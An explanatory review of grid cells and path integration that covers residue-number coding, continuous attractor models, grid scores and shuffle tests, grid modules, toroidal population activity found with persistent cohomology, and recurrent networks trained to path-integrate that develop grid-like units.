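# Grid-like codes in neural networks trained to track position, and the methods that find them

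## Path integration and why a periodic code suits it

Path integration is the ability to keep track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Sailors call it dead reckoning. Speed and heading at each moment give a small displacement, and adding these displacements to a known starting point gives the current position. *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2009) cites behavioural studies in which rats foraged along winding paths of one to three metres and then returned home in a straight line without external cues. Because every error stays in the sum, the estimate drifts until a landmark corrects it.

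Two kinds of neuron in the mammalian brain fire according to where the animal is. A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires in one patch of a small environment, or in a few patches of a large one. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots that form a regular lattice across the whole floor. *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues, 2005) described these cells in rats running around a circular enclosure two metres wide. Each firing spot has six nearest neighbours at equal distances, so some authors call the lattice triangular and others hexagonal. The lattice persisted through half an hour of total darkness, and Hafting and colleagues concluded that path integration probably drives it.

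Since 2018, researchers have also trained artificial neural networks to path-integrate and looked for the same lattice in them. They disagree about how readily it appears and what to conclude when it does.

### Four properties of the grid code

A hexagonal firing pattern is only part of what needs explaining. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, a review of theories about why the brain uses this code, set out four properties that a full account must match:

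- A single grid cell fires at the corners of a hexagonal lattice of positions.
- Grid cells come in modules. The cells of one module share the same lattice spacing and orientation, but their lattices are shifted relative to one another, so that together they cover every position.
- One animal has several modules, each with a lattice of its own.
- Alongside the cells tuned to position alone there are conjunctive cells, which fire at the corners of a lattice only when the animal faces a particular direction.

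Grid spacings cluster around separate values, with sharp jumps between modules. *Optimal configurations of spatial scale for grid cell firing under noise* reproduces recordings from five rats that show this pattern. Pure and conjunctive cells are less clearly separated. Gerlei, Passlack and colleagues (2020), in *Grid cells are modulated by local head direction*, found that the individual firing fields of supposedly pure grid cells are also more active when the animal faces certain directions, and that these directions differ from field to field.

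*Locations in the Neocortex*, a theory paper about object recognition, describes a module's cells as filling a rhombus-shaped tile when they are arranged by the position of their lattices. As the animal walks, a bump of activity moves across the tile, and when it leaves by one edge it comes back in at the opposite edge. The bump's position on the tile is the module's phase. Joining the tile's opposite edges makes a torus, or doughnut shape, which experimenters later looked for in recordings.

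### Why shifted copies make updating easy

g(x) is the activity of all the relevant neurons when the animal is at position x. Path integration needs a mechanism that turns g(x) into g(x + Δx) whenever the animal takes a step Δx, using only the current activity and the step. Dorrell and Whittington compare how hard this is under different codes, treating each neuron as either on or off.

Updating position from movement is easy with place cells that have one field each. The active cell and the animal's step together determine which cell should be active next, so fixed connections between cells with neighbouring fields are enough. However, this code needs a separate cell for every position the animal has to tell apart. A code whose cells have several irregularly placed fields needs fewer cells, because a combination of active cells can mark a position and there are far more combinations than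 cells. But one active cell and a step north do not determine which cell should be active next, because the active cell has fields in several parts of the room and different cells have fields to the north of each. The brain would have to store, for every combination, the combination one step north of it, and would have to learn the whole list again for a different arrangement of fields.

A module of grid cells can use the same connections everywhere on the floor. Suppose that cell B's lattice is a copy of cell A's, shifted one step north. Each of B's fields then lies one step north of one of A's, so a step north should pass the activity from A to B whichever of A's fields the animal is in. A single module doesn't indicate which tile of the lattice the animal is on, but combining modules with different spacings resolves this ambiguity.

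### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose a corridor has positions numbered 0 to 59, and three modules have periods of 3, 4 and 5 positions. *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs* (Yim, Sadun and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of idealisation, in which a module with period λ has λ cells, one per phase, and exactly one of them is active at any position. The three modules then need 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 cells. The active cell in each module is given by the remainder when the position is divided by the module's period.

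| Position | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 23 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 36 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Position 23 has the code (2, 3, 3). One step to the right adds 1 to each remainder, and a remainder that reaches its period returns to 0. The result is (0, 0, 4), the code of position 24. The first two modules returned to 0 without a carry to any other module. In decimal notation, by contrast, going from 99 to 100 requires carrying a 1 from each column to the next.

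The codes first repeat at position 60, the least common multiple of the three periods. So 12 cells distinguish 60 positions, while a place code would need 60 cells to do the same. The gain is this large because no two of the periods share a common factor. The same 12 cells in modules of 2, 4 and 6 would distinguish only 12 positions, no more than 12 place cells would.

In *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008) identified the scheme as a residue number system, which computer engineers use for fast parallel arithmetic. The number of cells it saves grows quickly with more modules. Periods of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 would take 80 cells and cover just over a million positions. The periods can also all be of similar size, which suits an animal whose largest lattice is far smaller than its territory. In an earlier preprint, *Triangular lattice neurons may implement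 an advanced numeral system*, Burak, Brookings and Fiete used this point to distinguish the code from a Fourier transform, the other obvious way to build a location from periodic pieces. Unlike a residue code, a Fourier transform needs wavelengths as long as the whole range to produce a single bump of position.

Real positions vary continuously, and neurons are imprecise. With periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 cm, the exact phases do not recur for more than 23 metres. But if each phase can be read only to within 1 cm, the code at 108 cm is indistinguishable from the code at zero. Fiete and colleagues therefore computed numerically the range over which the code stays unambiguous, using twelve modules with periods from 30 to 74 cm and five distinguishable phases in each. They worked in one dimension and expected the result to carry over to two. The range was 2 km in each direction at a resolution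 of 6 cm, from roughly 50,000 neurons. Covering the same area with place cells that have one field each would take about ten billion neurons, and the rat's entorhinal cortex has about 100,000.

That estimate assumes twelve modules. In the fit that Fiete and colleagues report, removing one module divides the range by about 2.7. At the same precision, a rat with five modules would have a range of only a few metres, and Dorrell and Whittington say that a rodent has a handful of modules. The range may therefore be far shorter than kilometres, though the argument that the code is economical still holds.

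The code also has a drawback. In the table, positions 0 and 1 are neighbours but have no active cell in common, while positions 0 and 36 share two of their three. In real grid cells, the firing fields are broad enough for nearby positions to have similar codes, but beyond the width of a field, similarity between codes no longer indicates distance. Fiete and colleagues see this as useful for detecting errors. If the animal in the example never leaves positions 0 to 11, an error in any one module always produces the code of a position outside that range, so it can be detected.

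Reading the code is harder than updating it. Yim and colleagues model a place cell as a unit that sums weighted grid inputs and fires above a threshold. They prove that such a unit can produce any arrangement of fields only over a distance that grows with the sum of the grid periods. By contrast, the range over which the code is unique grows with the product of the periods.

### The continuous attractor model

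The leading explanation of how neurons could carry out this arithmetic is the continuous attractor network, which *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026) describes as a recurrently connected population whose activity forms a localised bump. The bump can sit anywhere along a continuous range of positions. It stays in place when input stops, and suitable input moves it along the range. In the simplest case, the neurons form a ring, and the bump's position on the ring represents the direction the animal is facing. Grid cells need the same mechanism in two dimensions.

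Burak and Fiete simulated a square sheet of 128 × 128 neurons with opposite edges connected. All the neurons receive the same steady excitation, and each inhibits a ring of others around it while barely affecting those closest to it. Inhibition alone is enough to produce a pattern, though textbook descriptions of such networks also have each neuron excite its near neighbours. Uniform activity across the sheet is unstable, so small differences grow and the activity breaks up into separate blobs. The blobs settle into a hexagonal lattice because each keeps the others at a distance, and the width of the inhibitory ring sets the spacing between them.

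Sliding the whole lattice of blobs sideways leaves it just as stable, because the wiring doesn't favour any one location. These equivalent states make up the continuous attractor, and Burak and Fiete compare them to the floor of a trough. A distorted or rotated pattern is up on the walls and falls back to the floor within a few hundred milliseconds. Because a shifted pattern is still on the floor, it stays where it is, which lets the network hold a position in memory.

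To turn a memory into an integrator, the network has to move the pattern with the animal. Burak and Fiete gave every neuron a preferred direction, north, south, east or west, and spread the four types evenly over the sheet. Each neuron receives extra input when the animal runs in its preferred direction, and its ring of inhibition is centred slightly in that direction along the sheet instead of on the neuron itself. The spot an east neuron suppresses least is therefore slightly to its east, so it pushes the pattern that way. While the animal stands still, the four groups push equally and the pattern stays in place. When the animal runs east, the east neurons receive more input than the west neurons, and the whole pattern moves east at a speed proportional to the animal's.

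In the 2008 preprint of *Accurate path integration* the rule for the activity sᵢ of neuron i amounts to

τ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + f(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ sⱼ + Bᵢ), with Bᵢ = 1 + α eᵢ·v.

Here Wᵢⱼ is the connection from neuron j to neuron i, f replaces negative values with zero, τ is 10 milliseconds, eᵢ is the neuron's preferred direction and v is the animal's velocity. α is about 0.1, so running at one metre per second raises the input by only a tenth for neurons whose preferred direction matches the animal's. The rings of inhibition are off centre by two neurons.

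As the pattern moves across the sheet, each neuron fires whenever a blob passes over it. Marking the animal's location on a map of the floor each time a given neuron fires produces a hexagonal lattice. The neuron's neighbours on the sheet produce the same lattice, shifted. Modellers arrange the neurons on a sheet only for convenience, since scrambling their locations while keeping their connections would leave every map unchanged.

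A network like this has a single spacing and orientation, since one speed of flow has to match one running speed. The review *Network mechanisms of grid cells* concludes that different spacings need separate networks, one per module.

Given the recorded velocity of a real rat, the simulated sheet without noise accumulated less than 15 cm of error over 260 metres and 20 minutes, compared with a lattice spacing of about 48 cm. Random firing makes the pattern drift between equally stable positions, so the network doesn't correct the error. Burak and Fiete estimate that a noisy sheet of 10,000 neurons would hold a usable lattice for about 400 seconds, and that this time is proportional to the number of neurons. Noise therefore favours large modules, whereas the calculation in the previous section favours splitting a fixed number of neurons into many small modules to cover the longest range. Burak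 and Fiete predicted few modules with many cells in each, which agrees with the later count of a handful of modules with thousands of cells each.

The main rival to the attractor model holds that each cell forms its lattice independently, through the interference of rhythmic oscillations. Dorrell and Whittington judge that this theory cannot explain conjunctive cells, whereas the attractor model needs them to move the pattern. They also cite recent estimates of the connections between pure and conjunctive cells, which match the attractor model's shifted wiring. However, earlier attractor models do not predict the heading preferences that Gerlei and colleagues found in single fields.

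### Training a network on the same task

Burak and Fiete chose every connection by hand, and they say it is an open problem how a brain could develop such wiring. Another way to approach the question is to train an artificial network, where researchers specify the task and an optimiser finds the connections.

The network is usually recurrent, meaning that its hidden units feed back into themselves at each time step, which lets them hold a running estimate of position. The experimenter simulates an animal wandering around a box and records its velocity vₜ and true position at each step. The network starts from a hidden state that encodes the starting position and then receives only the velocity. Its hidden state updates by a rule such as hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U vₜ). This closely resembles the attractor equation, except that W and U start as random numbers. Another set of weights turns hₜ into an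 output at every step.

The experimenter compares this output with a readout target, an encoding of the true position. The target may be plain x and y coordinates or the activity of a few hundred simulated place cells, each with its own preferred spot in the box. Backpropagation through time treats the run as one deep network with a layer for each time step and the same weights in every layer. It traces each error backwards through these layers to find how much each weight contributed, and the optimiser then changes all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of simulated walks, the output follows the true position.

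The experimenter then freezes the weights, runs the network on new walks and averages each hidden unit's activity at each position. This gives the unit's rate map, the same kind of map that neuroscientists make for a cell. The experimenter can then compute the same grid score that neuroscientists use, which measures how well the map matches itself after a 60-degree rotation. The error depends only on the output, so training doesn't directly specify what the hidden units should do, although the choice of target can favour one solution over another.

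Interpretability researchers, who study a network's internal activity to work out what it computes, care about this case because the network learns a coordinate system whose form in the brain is known. They can check whether their methods detect that form when it is present and give a negative result when it is absent, which is rarely possible for other things networks learn.

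## How the hexagonal code was found in the rat brain

Neuroscientists found the grid code's lattice in 2005 by mapping where single cells fire, its modules in 2012 by recording many cells in the same animal, and its torus in 2022 by analyzing the joint activity of whole modules. Each discovery required more cells than the one before and a different analysis.

### A larger arena

By 2004, researchers knew that some neurons in the upper rear part of the medial entorhinal cortex, one step upstream of the hippocampus, fire when a rat is in any of several separate spots. Nobody had noticed a pattern in these spots. The usual enclosures were about a metre wide, which left room for only a few of them.

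Hafting and colleagues used a circular floor two metres across, so that it would be large enough to show any regular pattern in the neurons' firing. They implanted tetrodes in 14 rats. A tetrode is a bundle of four fine wires that picks up the electrical spikes of nearby neurons, and experimenters tell the neurons apart by how large each spike appears on the different wires. The team lowered the tetrodes by about 50 micrometres a day until they reached layer II of the target area. The rats then chased scattered food, which took them over the whole floor, while a camera recorded the position of a light on each rat's head 50 times a second.

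The analysis starts with the rate map. Hafting (2005), in *Supplementary Methods*, estimates a cell's firing rate at a point x as

λ(x) = Σᵢ g((sᵢ − x)/h) / ∫ g((y(t) − x)/h) dt.

Here sᵢ is the rat's location at the cell's i-th spike, y(t) is its location at time t, g is a bell-shaped curve, and h is 3 cm. The fraction divides the number of spikes near x by the time the rat spent near x. Without the division, a cell would seem tuned to whatever part of the floor the rat visited most.

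Next, the experimenters shift a copy of the map and compute its correlation with the original over the area where the two overlap. Plotting the correlation for every possible shift gives a second map, the spatial autocorrelogram. It always has a peak at the centre, because an unshifted copy matches perfectly. Any other peak marks a shift that moves the cell's firing fields onto one another. Since the autocorrelogram pools all the fields, it reveals a regular arrangement even when the fields differ in strength. It also discards phase, so two cells whose lattices are shifted copies of each other have nearly the same autocorrelogram.

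All 45 cells that Hafting and colleagues recorded in the large circular enclosure fired in a repeating triangular pattern. Six peaks surrounded the centre of each cell's autocorrelogram. Their average distance from the centre ranged from 39 to 73 cm across cells, but within one cell the six distances had a standard deviation of only about 3 cm. The angles between the peaks were multiples of 60 degrees, give or take 7.

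Hafting and colleagues changed the surroundings to find out what the lattice depends on. In a larger enclosure a cell had more fields at the same density, so the walls did not set the spacing. When they moved a cue card a quarter of the way around the wall, the lattices of all 24 cells they tested turned with it. In darkness the spacing stayed the same, but most cells' fields became slightly blurred or displaced. In an unfamiliar room the lattice appeared at once, and a cell's firing in the first two minutes correlated at 0.53 with its firing at the end of the session. Landmarks therefore seem to control the lattice's position and orientation, while the spacing comes from inside the brain.

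Cells on the same tetrode had almost identical spacings and orientations, with standard deviations of 2.1 cm and 1.8 degrees, but their phases were unrelated. Tetrodes further down the entorhinal cortex picked up cells with wider spacings.

### The grid score

Hafting and colleagues identified the lattice from the distances and angles of the peaks. Researchers with hundreds or thousands of cells to sort usually reduce the autocorrelogram to a single number, the grid score. *Perineuronal nets stabilize the grid cell network*, a study of the protein meshes that surround some neurons, gives a typical procedure:

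1. Compute the cell's rate map and its autocorrelogram.
2. Find the central peak and the six peaks nearest to it.
3. Cut out a ring that contains the six peaks. Its inner edge lies at half the distance to the nearest peak, and its outer edge at one and a half times the distance to the farthest of the six.
4. Rotate the ring by 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees, and correlate each rotated copy with the original.
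5. Take the lower of the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees, and subtract the highest of those at 30, 90 and 150 degrees.

The score is min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀). Cutting out the centre matters because the central peak is roughly round and would match itself at any angle.

To see how the score varies between patterns, suppose the values around an idealised ring follow a cosine with n evenly spaced peaks. The correlation between the ring and a copy rotated by an angle α is then cos(nα).

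| Pattern | Peaks on the ring | r₃₀ | r₆₀ | r₉₀ | r₁₂₀ | r₁₅₀ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagonal lattice | 6 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Square lattice | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Parallel stripes | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Real cells score below 2, partly because their peaks are narrower than a cosine's. *Framing of grid cells within and beyond navigation boundaries* analyses recordings from seven rats and reports an average score of 1.26 for the rate maps that passed a strict selection.

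The grid score detects hexagons specifically. A cell that fires in perfectly regular stripes or squares gets a negative score, which may be lower than the score of a cell with no pattern. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a cell has no periodic code.

Laboratories also differ in how they choose the ring. *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice* tries circular samples of different sizes and keeps the highest score. Keeping the highest score also raises the scores of random maps, so a cutoff that suits one version of the procedure may be too lenient for another.

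### What a shuffle can test

Irregular firing fields sometimes form a roughly hexagonal pattern by chance. To judge whether a score is higher than chance would produce, experimenters compute the same score on scrambled data to get a null distribution.

The usual shuffle keeps the animal's path and the cell's sequence of spikes but shifts one in time relative to the other. The mouse imaging study shifts each cell's activity by a random interval of at least 30 seconds, wraps the end of the session around to the beginning, and repeats this 1,000 times per cell. *Impaired spatial coding and neuronal hyperactivity in the medial entorhinal cortex*, a study of mice with a gene change linked to Alzheimer's disease, combines 115,000 shuffled scores into one distribution and sets its cutoff for a grid cell at the 95th percentile, a score of 0.468. One in twenty shuffled maps passes such a cutoff, so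 in a recording of 1,000 cells that resembled them, about 50 would be classified as grid cells.

Sliding the spikes in time has a more serious weakness. It moves each spike to where the animal was at some other moment, so the firing fields disappear. *Framing of grid cells* argues that this shuffle can show only that a cell is tuned to position, not that its fields form a particular pattern. A cell with five stable but irregularly placed fields has strong peaks in its autocorrelogram, so it may easily outscore shuffled maps, which have no proper fields. The study instead resampled each cell's spikes in a way that preserves part of its spatial firing. This separates stable but noisy lattices from those that arise by chance. Of 1,332 recorded units, 308 passed the whole selection.

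Another solution is to keep the fields and scramble only their arrangement. *Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields* applies this "field shuffle" to cells that respond to the walls of an enclosure. The procedure finds the peaks in the rate map, cuts the map into one piece per peak, and puts the pieces back at random positions and angles. For grid cells, the corresponding test is whether a cell's fields form a more hexagonal pattern than the same fields scattered at random. The number of cells classified as grid cells therefore depends on the shuffle, because a time shift can let through cells with several irregularly arranged fields, which a field shuffle is designed to exclude.

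### Modules

In the 2005 data, grid spacing seemed to increase smoothly from the top of the entorhinal cortex to the bottom. But the attractor model, which needs a separate network for each spacing, implied that it should increase in distinct steps. According to the review *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex*, theorists predicted separate modules before anyone had recorded enough cells to see them.

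Stensola, Stensola and colleagues (2012), in *The entorhinal grid map is discretized*, tested this by recording many more cells per animal. They recorded 968 grid cells from 15 rats, with up to 186 in a single rat. In five rats, the tetrodes moved along the entorhinal cortex from top to bottom. The other ten rats each had twelve independently movable tetrodes that sampled a wide area.

Spacing increased in steps in every rat. In one rat with 62 grid cells, the spacings clustered around 39, 48, 65 and 98 cm. To test whether the clusters were real, Stensola and colleagues sorted the cells into bins by spacing and measured how sharply the counts changed from bin to bin. The changes were larger than in shuffled data, and also larger than the corresponding changes in recording depth, so uneven sampling along the electrode track does not explain the steps. Earlier studies had missed the steps because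 each rat has its own set of spacings, and pooling data from several rats fills the gaps.

Across animals, each module's spacing averaged 1.42 times that of the next smaller module. This is close to the square root of 2, a ratio that would double the area of the lattice's tile with each step up. At that ratio, the largest of five modules has about four times the spacing of the smallest. Individual rats deviated from the average, and the four clusters above have ratios of about 1.25, 1.34 and 1.5.

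Orientation changed at the same boundaries as spacing. Pairs of cells with different spacings differed in orientation 2.7 times as much as pairs with similar spacings. The boundaries were much less clear in the tissue, where 37 percent of recording sites contained cells from more than one module. Stensola and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to assign cells to modules based on the spacing, orientation and distortion of each lattice. They found at most four or five modules in a rat. Because the electrodes had covered at most half of the entorhinal cortex's top-to-bottom extent, they estimated that the total is in the upper single digits.

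They also tested whether modules act independently. Four rats moved from a familiar square box, 150 cm on each side, to a version with one side shortened to 100 cm. The lattices barely changed in the module with the smallest spacing. In modules with larger spacing, the lattices shrank along the shortened side by as much as the box had. Cells in the same module always responded together. This complicates the earlier finding that walls do not set the spacing, because some modules adjust, at least temporarily, when a familiar box changes shape.

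### The torus in the joint activity

Rate maps describe cells one at a time, but the attractor model predicts that the joint activity of all the cells in a module stays on the surface of a torus, whatever the animal is doing.

The firing rates of 149 cells at one moment can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with 149 dimensions. A recording is then a cloud of points, one for each moment. The cloud would spread out in all directions if the cells fired independently, but it has a definite shape if connections between the cells allow only certain combinations of activity.

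In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) looked for this shape with Neuropixels, silicon probes that record from hundreds of cells at once. They recorded 7,671 cells in three rats. To find the modules, they grouped cells with similar autocorrelograms, without requiring the pattern to be hexagonal. This gave six modules of 66 to 189 cells each. Grid cells made up 8 to 26 percent of the cells in a recording. Gardner and colleagues at first left out the conjunctive cells, because tuning to heading adds another dimension to the cloud.

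The researchers simplified the data in two stages before looking for its shape. First, they took the 15,000 moments of highest overall activity and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data varies most. They kept the first six components. The later ones carried little information about the rat's position, and the geometry of the lattice also suggests six. A hexagonal lattice is roughly the sum of three sets of stripes at 60 degrees to one another, and specifying how far the stripes have shifted takes a sine and a cosine for each set, or six numbers in total. Then the researchers reduced the 15,000 points to 1,200 representative ones.

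To visualise the activity, the researchers used UMAP, an algorithm that compresses data into a few dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring points together. The compressed data formed a visible doughnut, and the activity moved smoothly over its surface as the rat ran. A UMAP picture offers no simple way to test whether the shape is really a torus, so they tested this with persistent cohomology, which counts the holes in a cloud of points.

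The method replaces every point with a small ball and enlarges all the balls together. As the balls grow, they merge into a shape that may contain holes (loops or hollow cavities), which fill in as the balls grow further. The method draws a bar for each hole to show the range of ball sizes over which it exists, and the full set of bars is the barcode. Accidental gaps between points produce short bars, and large features of the shape produce long ones. Persistent homology gives the same barcode, but the cohomology version runs faster and also yields coordinates along each loop.

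The number of long bars distinguishes several shapes:

| Shape | Connected pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Surface of a sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Three-dimensional torus | 1 | 3 | 3 |

One of the torus's two loops runs the long way around the doughnut, and the other runs around its tube. Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, tested the method on simulated cells whose activity had a known shape. The barcodes matched a ring for cells tuned only to heading, a torus for a module of grid cells, and a three-dimensional torus for conjunctive cells.

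In the open arena, all six modules that Gardner and colleagues recorded had one piece, two loops and one cavity. As a control, they shifted each cell's spikes in time by a different random amount, which keeps each cell's own firing but destroys the coordination between cells. None of the barcodes from 1,000 such shuffles had bars as long as the real ones. They call this significance test a heuristic because statisticians have not settled how to test barcodes.

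A barcode doesn't identify a shape uniquely. Two rings and a sphere that all touch at one point have the same counts as a torus. Gardner and colleagues therefore used the two loops to assign each moment a pair of angles as coordinates on the presumed torus. Nearly every cell fired in a single patch of these coordinates. The two axes met at 60 degrees, as expected if the torus comes from joining the opposite edges of a rhombus. For five of the six modules, position on the torus gave more information about a cell's firing than the rat's position on the floor did.

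### The same torus on a track and in sleep

The torus in the open arena could arise even if the cells have no influence on one another. If something outside the module makes each cell fire on a hexagonal lattice, the cells' joint activity will trace a torus as the rat walks around. Gardner and colleagues therefore looked at situations in which this explanation predicts a change.

In one experiment, the rats ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, where the lattices of individual cells became distorted. The cells' combined activity still formed a torus, and each cell fired in about the same patch of the torus as it had in the arena. The centre of a cell's patch moved by about 32 degrees on average between the arena and the track, compared with 136 degrees when the experimenters mismatched the cells at random.

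They also recorded the rats asleep in a small box. The torus appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. Cells that had been neighbours on the torus in the arena were still neighbours during sleep. A sleeping rat isn't moving through an environment, so its current position cannot be coordinating the cells.

Gardner and colleagues found one of the missing tori when they divided the module's cells by firing pattern. In slow-wave sleep, the 69 cells that fired in bursts had a toroidal barcode, although the module's full set of 111 non-conjunctive cells did not. The module that showed no torus in either kind of sleep had only 72 non-conjunctive cells, which Gardner and colleagues suggest was too few.

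Gardner and colleagues conclude that connections within the entorhinal cortex keep the activity on the torus. Their evidence is the track and sleep recordings. Hippocampal place cells change how they fire together in these conditions, and only the attractor model predicts that the torus will stay the same. They do not rule out that inputs from outside the entorhinal cortex also contribute.

### What can hide or create a torus

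In simulations by Kang and colleagues, the method needed about 20 idealised grid cells to detect the torus reliably. With realistic randomness in the spikes, it needed about 80, and Kang and colleagues expect that real recordings may need many more. The method failed when the lattice spacing was larger than the enclosure, because the animal then never visited every part of a tile.

They also replaced the activity of single cells with random weighted sums of the activity of many cells. The rate maps of these sums no longer looked like those of grid cells, but they could detect the torus about as reliably as before. A grid score computed for each unit separately can therefore miss a code carried by the whole population.

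In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) reanalysed the recordings of Gardner and colleagues. They scored each barcode from 0 to 1 by its similarity to that of an ideal torus, with separate scores for loops and cavities. All six modules had passed the original yes-or-no test, but their scores differed widely. When only the non-conjunctive cells were included, the cavity score was 0.34 in one rat's module and 0.86 in another's.

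di Sarra and colleagues then moved individual spikes by small random amounts of time. Shifts of roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds, depending on the module, destroyed the torus but had little effect on grid scores. The difference makes sense, because a rat takes three to five seconds to run from one firing field to the next. Moving a spike by half a second barely shifts it on the rate map, but it can disrupt which cells fire together at a given moment.

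These critical times are close to the periods of two brain rhythms, theta at about 125 milliseconds and eta at about 250 milliseconds. To test whether the rhythms matter, di Sarra and colleagues simulated grid cells that fire at random around hexagonally arranged fields and have no connections with one another. Their barcodes looked quite unlike those of real cells. When a rhythm modulated the firing rates, the simulated cells produced a torus much like the one in the recordings. Among the real modules, those with a stronger eta rhythm relative to theta had tori that withstood larger shifts.

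This weakens the case for an attractor network when it rests on awake recordings alone, because unconnected cells with a hexagonal lattice and a rhythm can produce a similar barcode. The evidence from sleep is less affected, because the simulated cells get their lattice from the animal's position, which does not change during sleep. A failed search for a torus is also weak evidence against a hexagonal code, because the jittered recordings had normal grid scores but no detectable torus.

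A perfect torus requires all the cells in a module to share exactly the same lattice. Redman, Acosta-Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules*, used the same recordings to check whether they do. Noise alone can make two cells appear to differ, so the researchers cut each recording into 30-second pieces, divided these at random into two halves, and measured every cell's grid spacing and orientation in both. The spacing of one cell differed by 1.7 cm on average between halves, while the spacing of different cells in the same module differed by 3.6 cm. Orientation differed on average by 1.4 degrees between halves and 1.9 degrees between cells. These averages cover 420 cells from eight recordings of modules, and most of the cells differed more from others in their module than between their own two halves.

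The variation is small, but it may be useful. If all the lattices in a module were identical, the same combinations of cells would be active in every tile, and the animal could not tell from that module which tile it was on. Slightly different lattices shift relative to one another over distance, so the combinations differ between tiles. In simulations by Redman and colleagues, a simple decoder using one module estimated position in a 1.5-metre box more accurately when the lattices varied by about the measured amount. They found a similar spread of spacings and orientations in artificial networks trained to path-integrate, so an artificial module need not have perfectly matched units to resemble a biological one.

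### What the experimenters knew beforehand

Earlier work had given Hafting and colleagues good reasons to record from the entorhinal cortex. The discovery of place cells had linked the hippocampus to position decades before, and several theorists had proposed that a general-purpose position signal must come from upstream of the hippocampus. Damage to the entorhinal cortex was known to disrupt rats' return journeys, and the 2004 recordings had already revealed cells there with several firing fields.

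Hafting and colleagues also knew which variable to plot. To make a rate map, an experimenter must choose a quantity and measure it alongside the spikes, and a lattice appears only if the choice is right. If they had plotted the same spikes against the rat's heading alone, most of the cells would have looked weakly tuned or not tuned at all. Because they knew the floor was two-dimensional, they made a flat map and used an enclosure wide enough in both directions to contain several repeats of the pattern. They did not know in advance that the fields would form a hexagonal lattice.

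Later researchers knew more about what to look for. The grid score assumes six-fold symmetry, Stensola and colleagues had a prediction of separate modules to test, and by 2022 the attractor model had already predicted the torus. Computing a barcode requires no record of where the animal was, but Gardner and colleagues used such a record to choose the cells. Even for the sleep analysis, they chose cells that had shown lattices while the rats ran around the arena.

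## The first trained networks with grid-like units, 2018

In 2018, two research groups reported lattice-like rate maps in recurrent networks trained to track position. Kanitscheider and Fiete had trained a recurrent network on several navigation tasks in 2016 but reported no such patterns. The two 2018 groups used different readout targets and described different lattices.

### A small network that outputs coordinates

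Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, used 100 recurrently connected units. Each unit has an internal state xᵢ and an activity uᵢ = tanh(xᵢ), which lies between −1 and 1. The state follows the rule

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ uⱼ + Σₖ Vᵢₖ Iₖ + bᵢ + ξᵢ.

W contains the connections between units, and V contains the connections from the two inputs I, the animal's speed and direction of movement. bᵢ is a learned constant and ξᵢ is random noise. Two output units estimate the animal's x and y coordinates as weighted sums of the activities.

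The simulated animal starts in the centre of an arena and moves for 500 time steps. If its next step would take it through a wall, the simulation draws new directions until one keeps it inside. Training minimises the squared error of the coordinates plus two penalties: one on large input and output weights, and one equal to the average squared activity of the units, which Cueva and Wei call a metabolic cost.

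They trained networks in square, triangular and hexagonal arenas and sorted the units by inspecting their rate maps:

- Grid-like units had several round or elliptical fields on a regular lattice. In the square arena the lattice was usually rectangular, and in the other two it was closer to triangular.
- Band-like units were active in stripes, usually parallel to one of the walls.
- Border units were active along part of the boundary, such as one wall of the square.
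- Most of the remaining units had stable but irregular maps, with one large field or several scattered ones.

Entorhinal cortex contains cells of all these types, but a rat's grid cells keep their hexagonal lattice in a square box. Cueva and Wei point out that laboratory rats have usually lived in enclosures of other shapes, and suggest testing whether a rat raised in a single square box would develop a square lattice. The network's lattices also had only a few repeats and lacked the range of spacings found across the brain's grid modules. The standard grid score, which detects only hexagons, would have missed the rectangular lattices. The theory in the next section explains why some networks form squares and others hexagons.

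The lattices appeared only under certain training conditions, so learning the task is not enough to produce them. Cueva and Wei had to add noise to the units and set the speed input to zero much of the time (for example, 90 percent), so that the network had to hold a position in memory while noise disturbed it. Networks trained with noise but no metabolic cost did not develop grid-like units.

Border-like units consistently appeared before grid-like units during training. Cueva and Wei compared the units' activity early, midway and late in training using t-SNE, an algorithm that places units with similar activity close together on a flat map. Early in training, every unit resembled a border unit. Some stayed that way and barely moved on the map, while the future grid-like units changed a great deal before their activity formed a lattice. Rats show the same order, with border cells present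 about two weeks after birth and grid cells maturing at about four weeks. The similarity is limited to the order, and Cueva and Wei acknowledge that their training method is biologically implausible.

They also tested the network on paths at least 10,000 times longer than those it had trained on. Its error stayed stable instead of growing as noise accumulated, because the network used the walls to correct itself. The error fell after each encounter with a wall, even though the only input that indicated a wall was the new directions drawn near it. Between encounters, the squared error grew roughly linearly. So the network integrated its movements, but its long-term accuracy depended on being in an enclosed arena.

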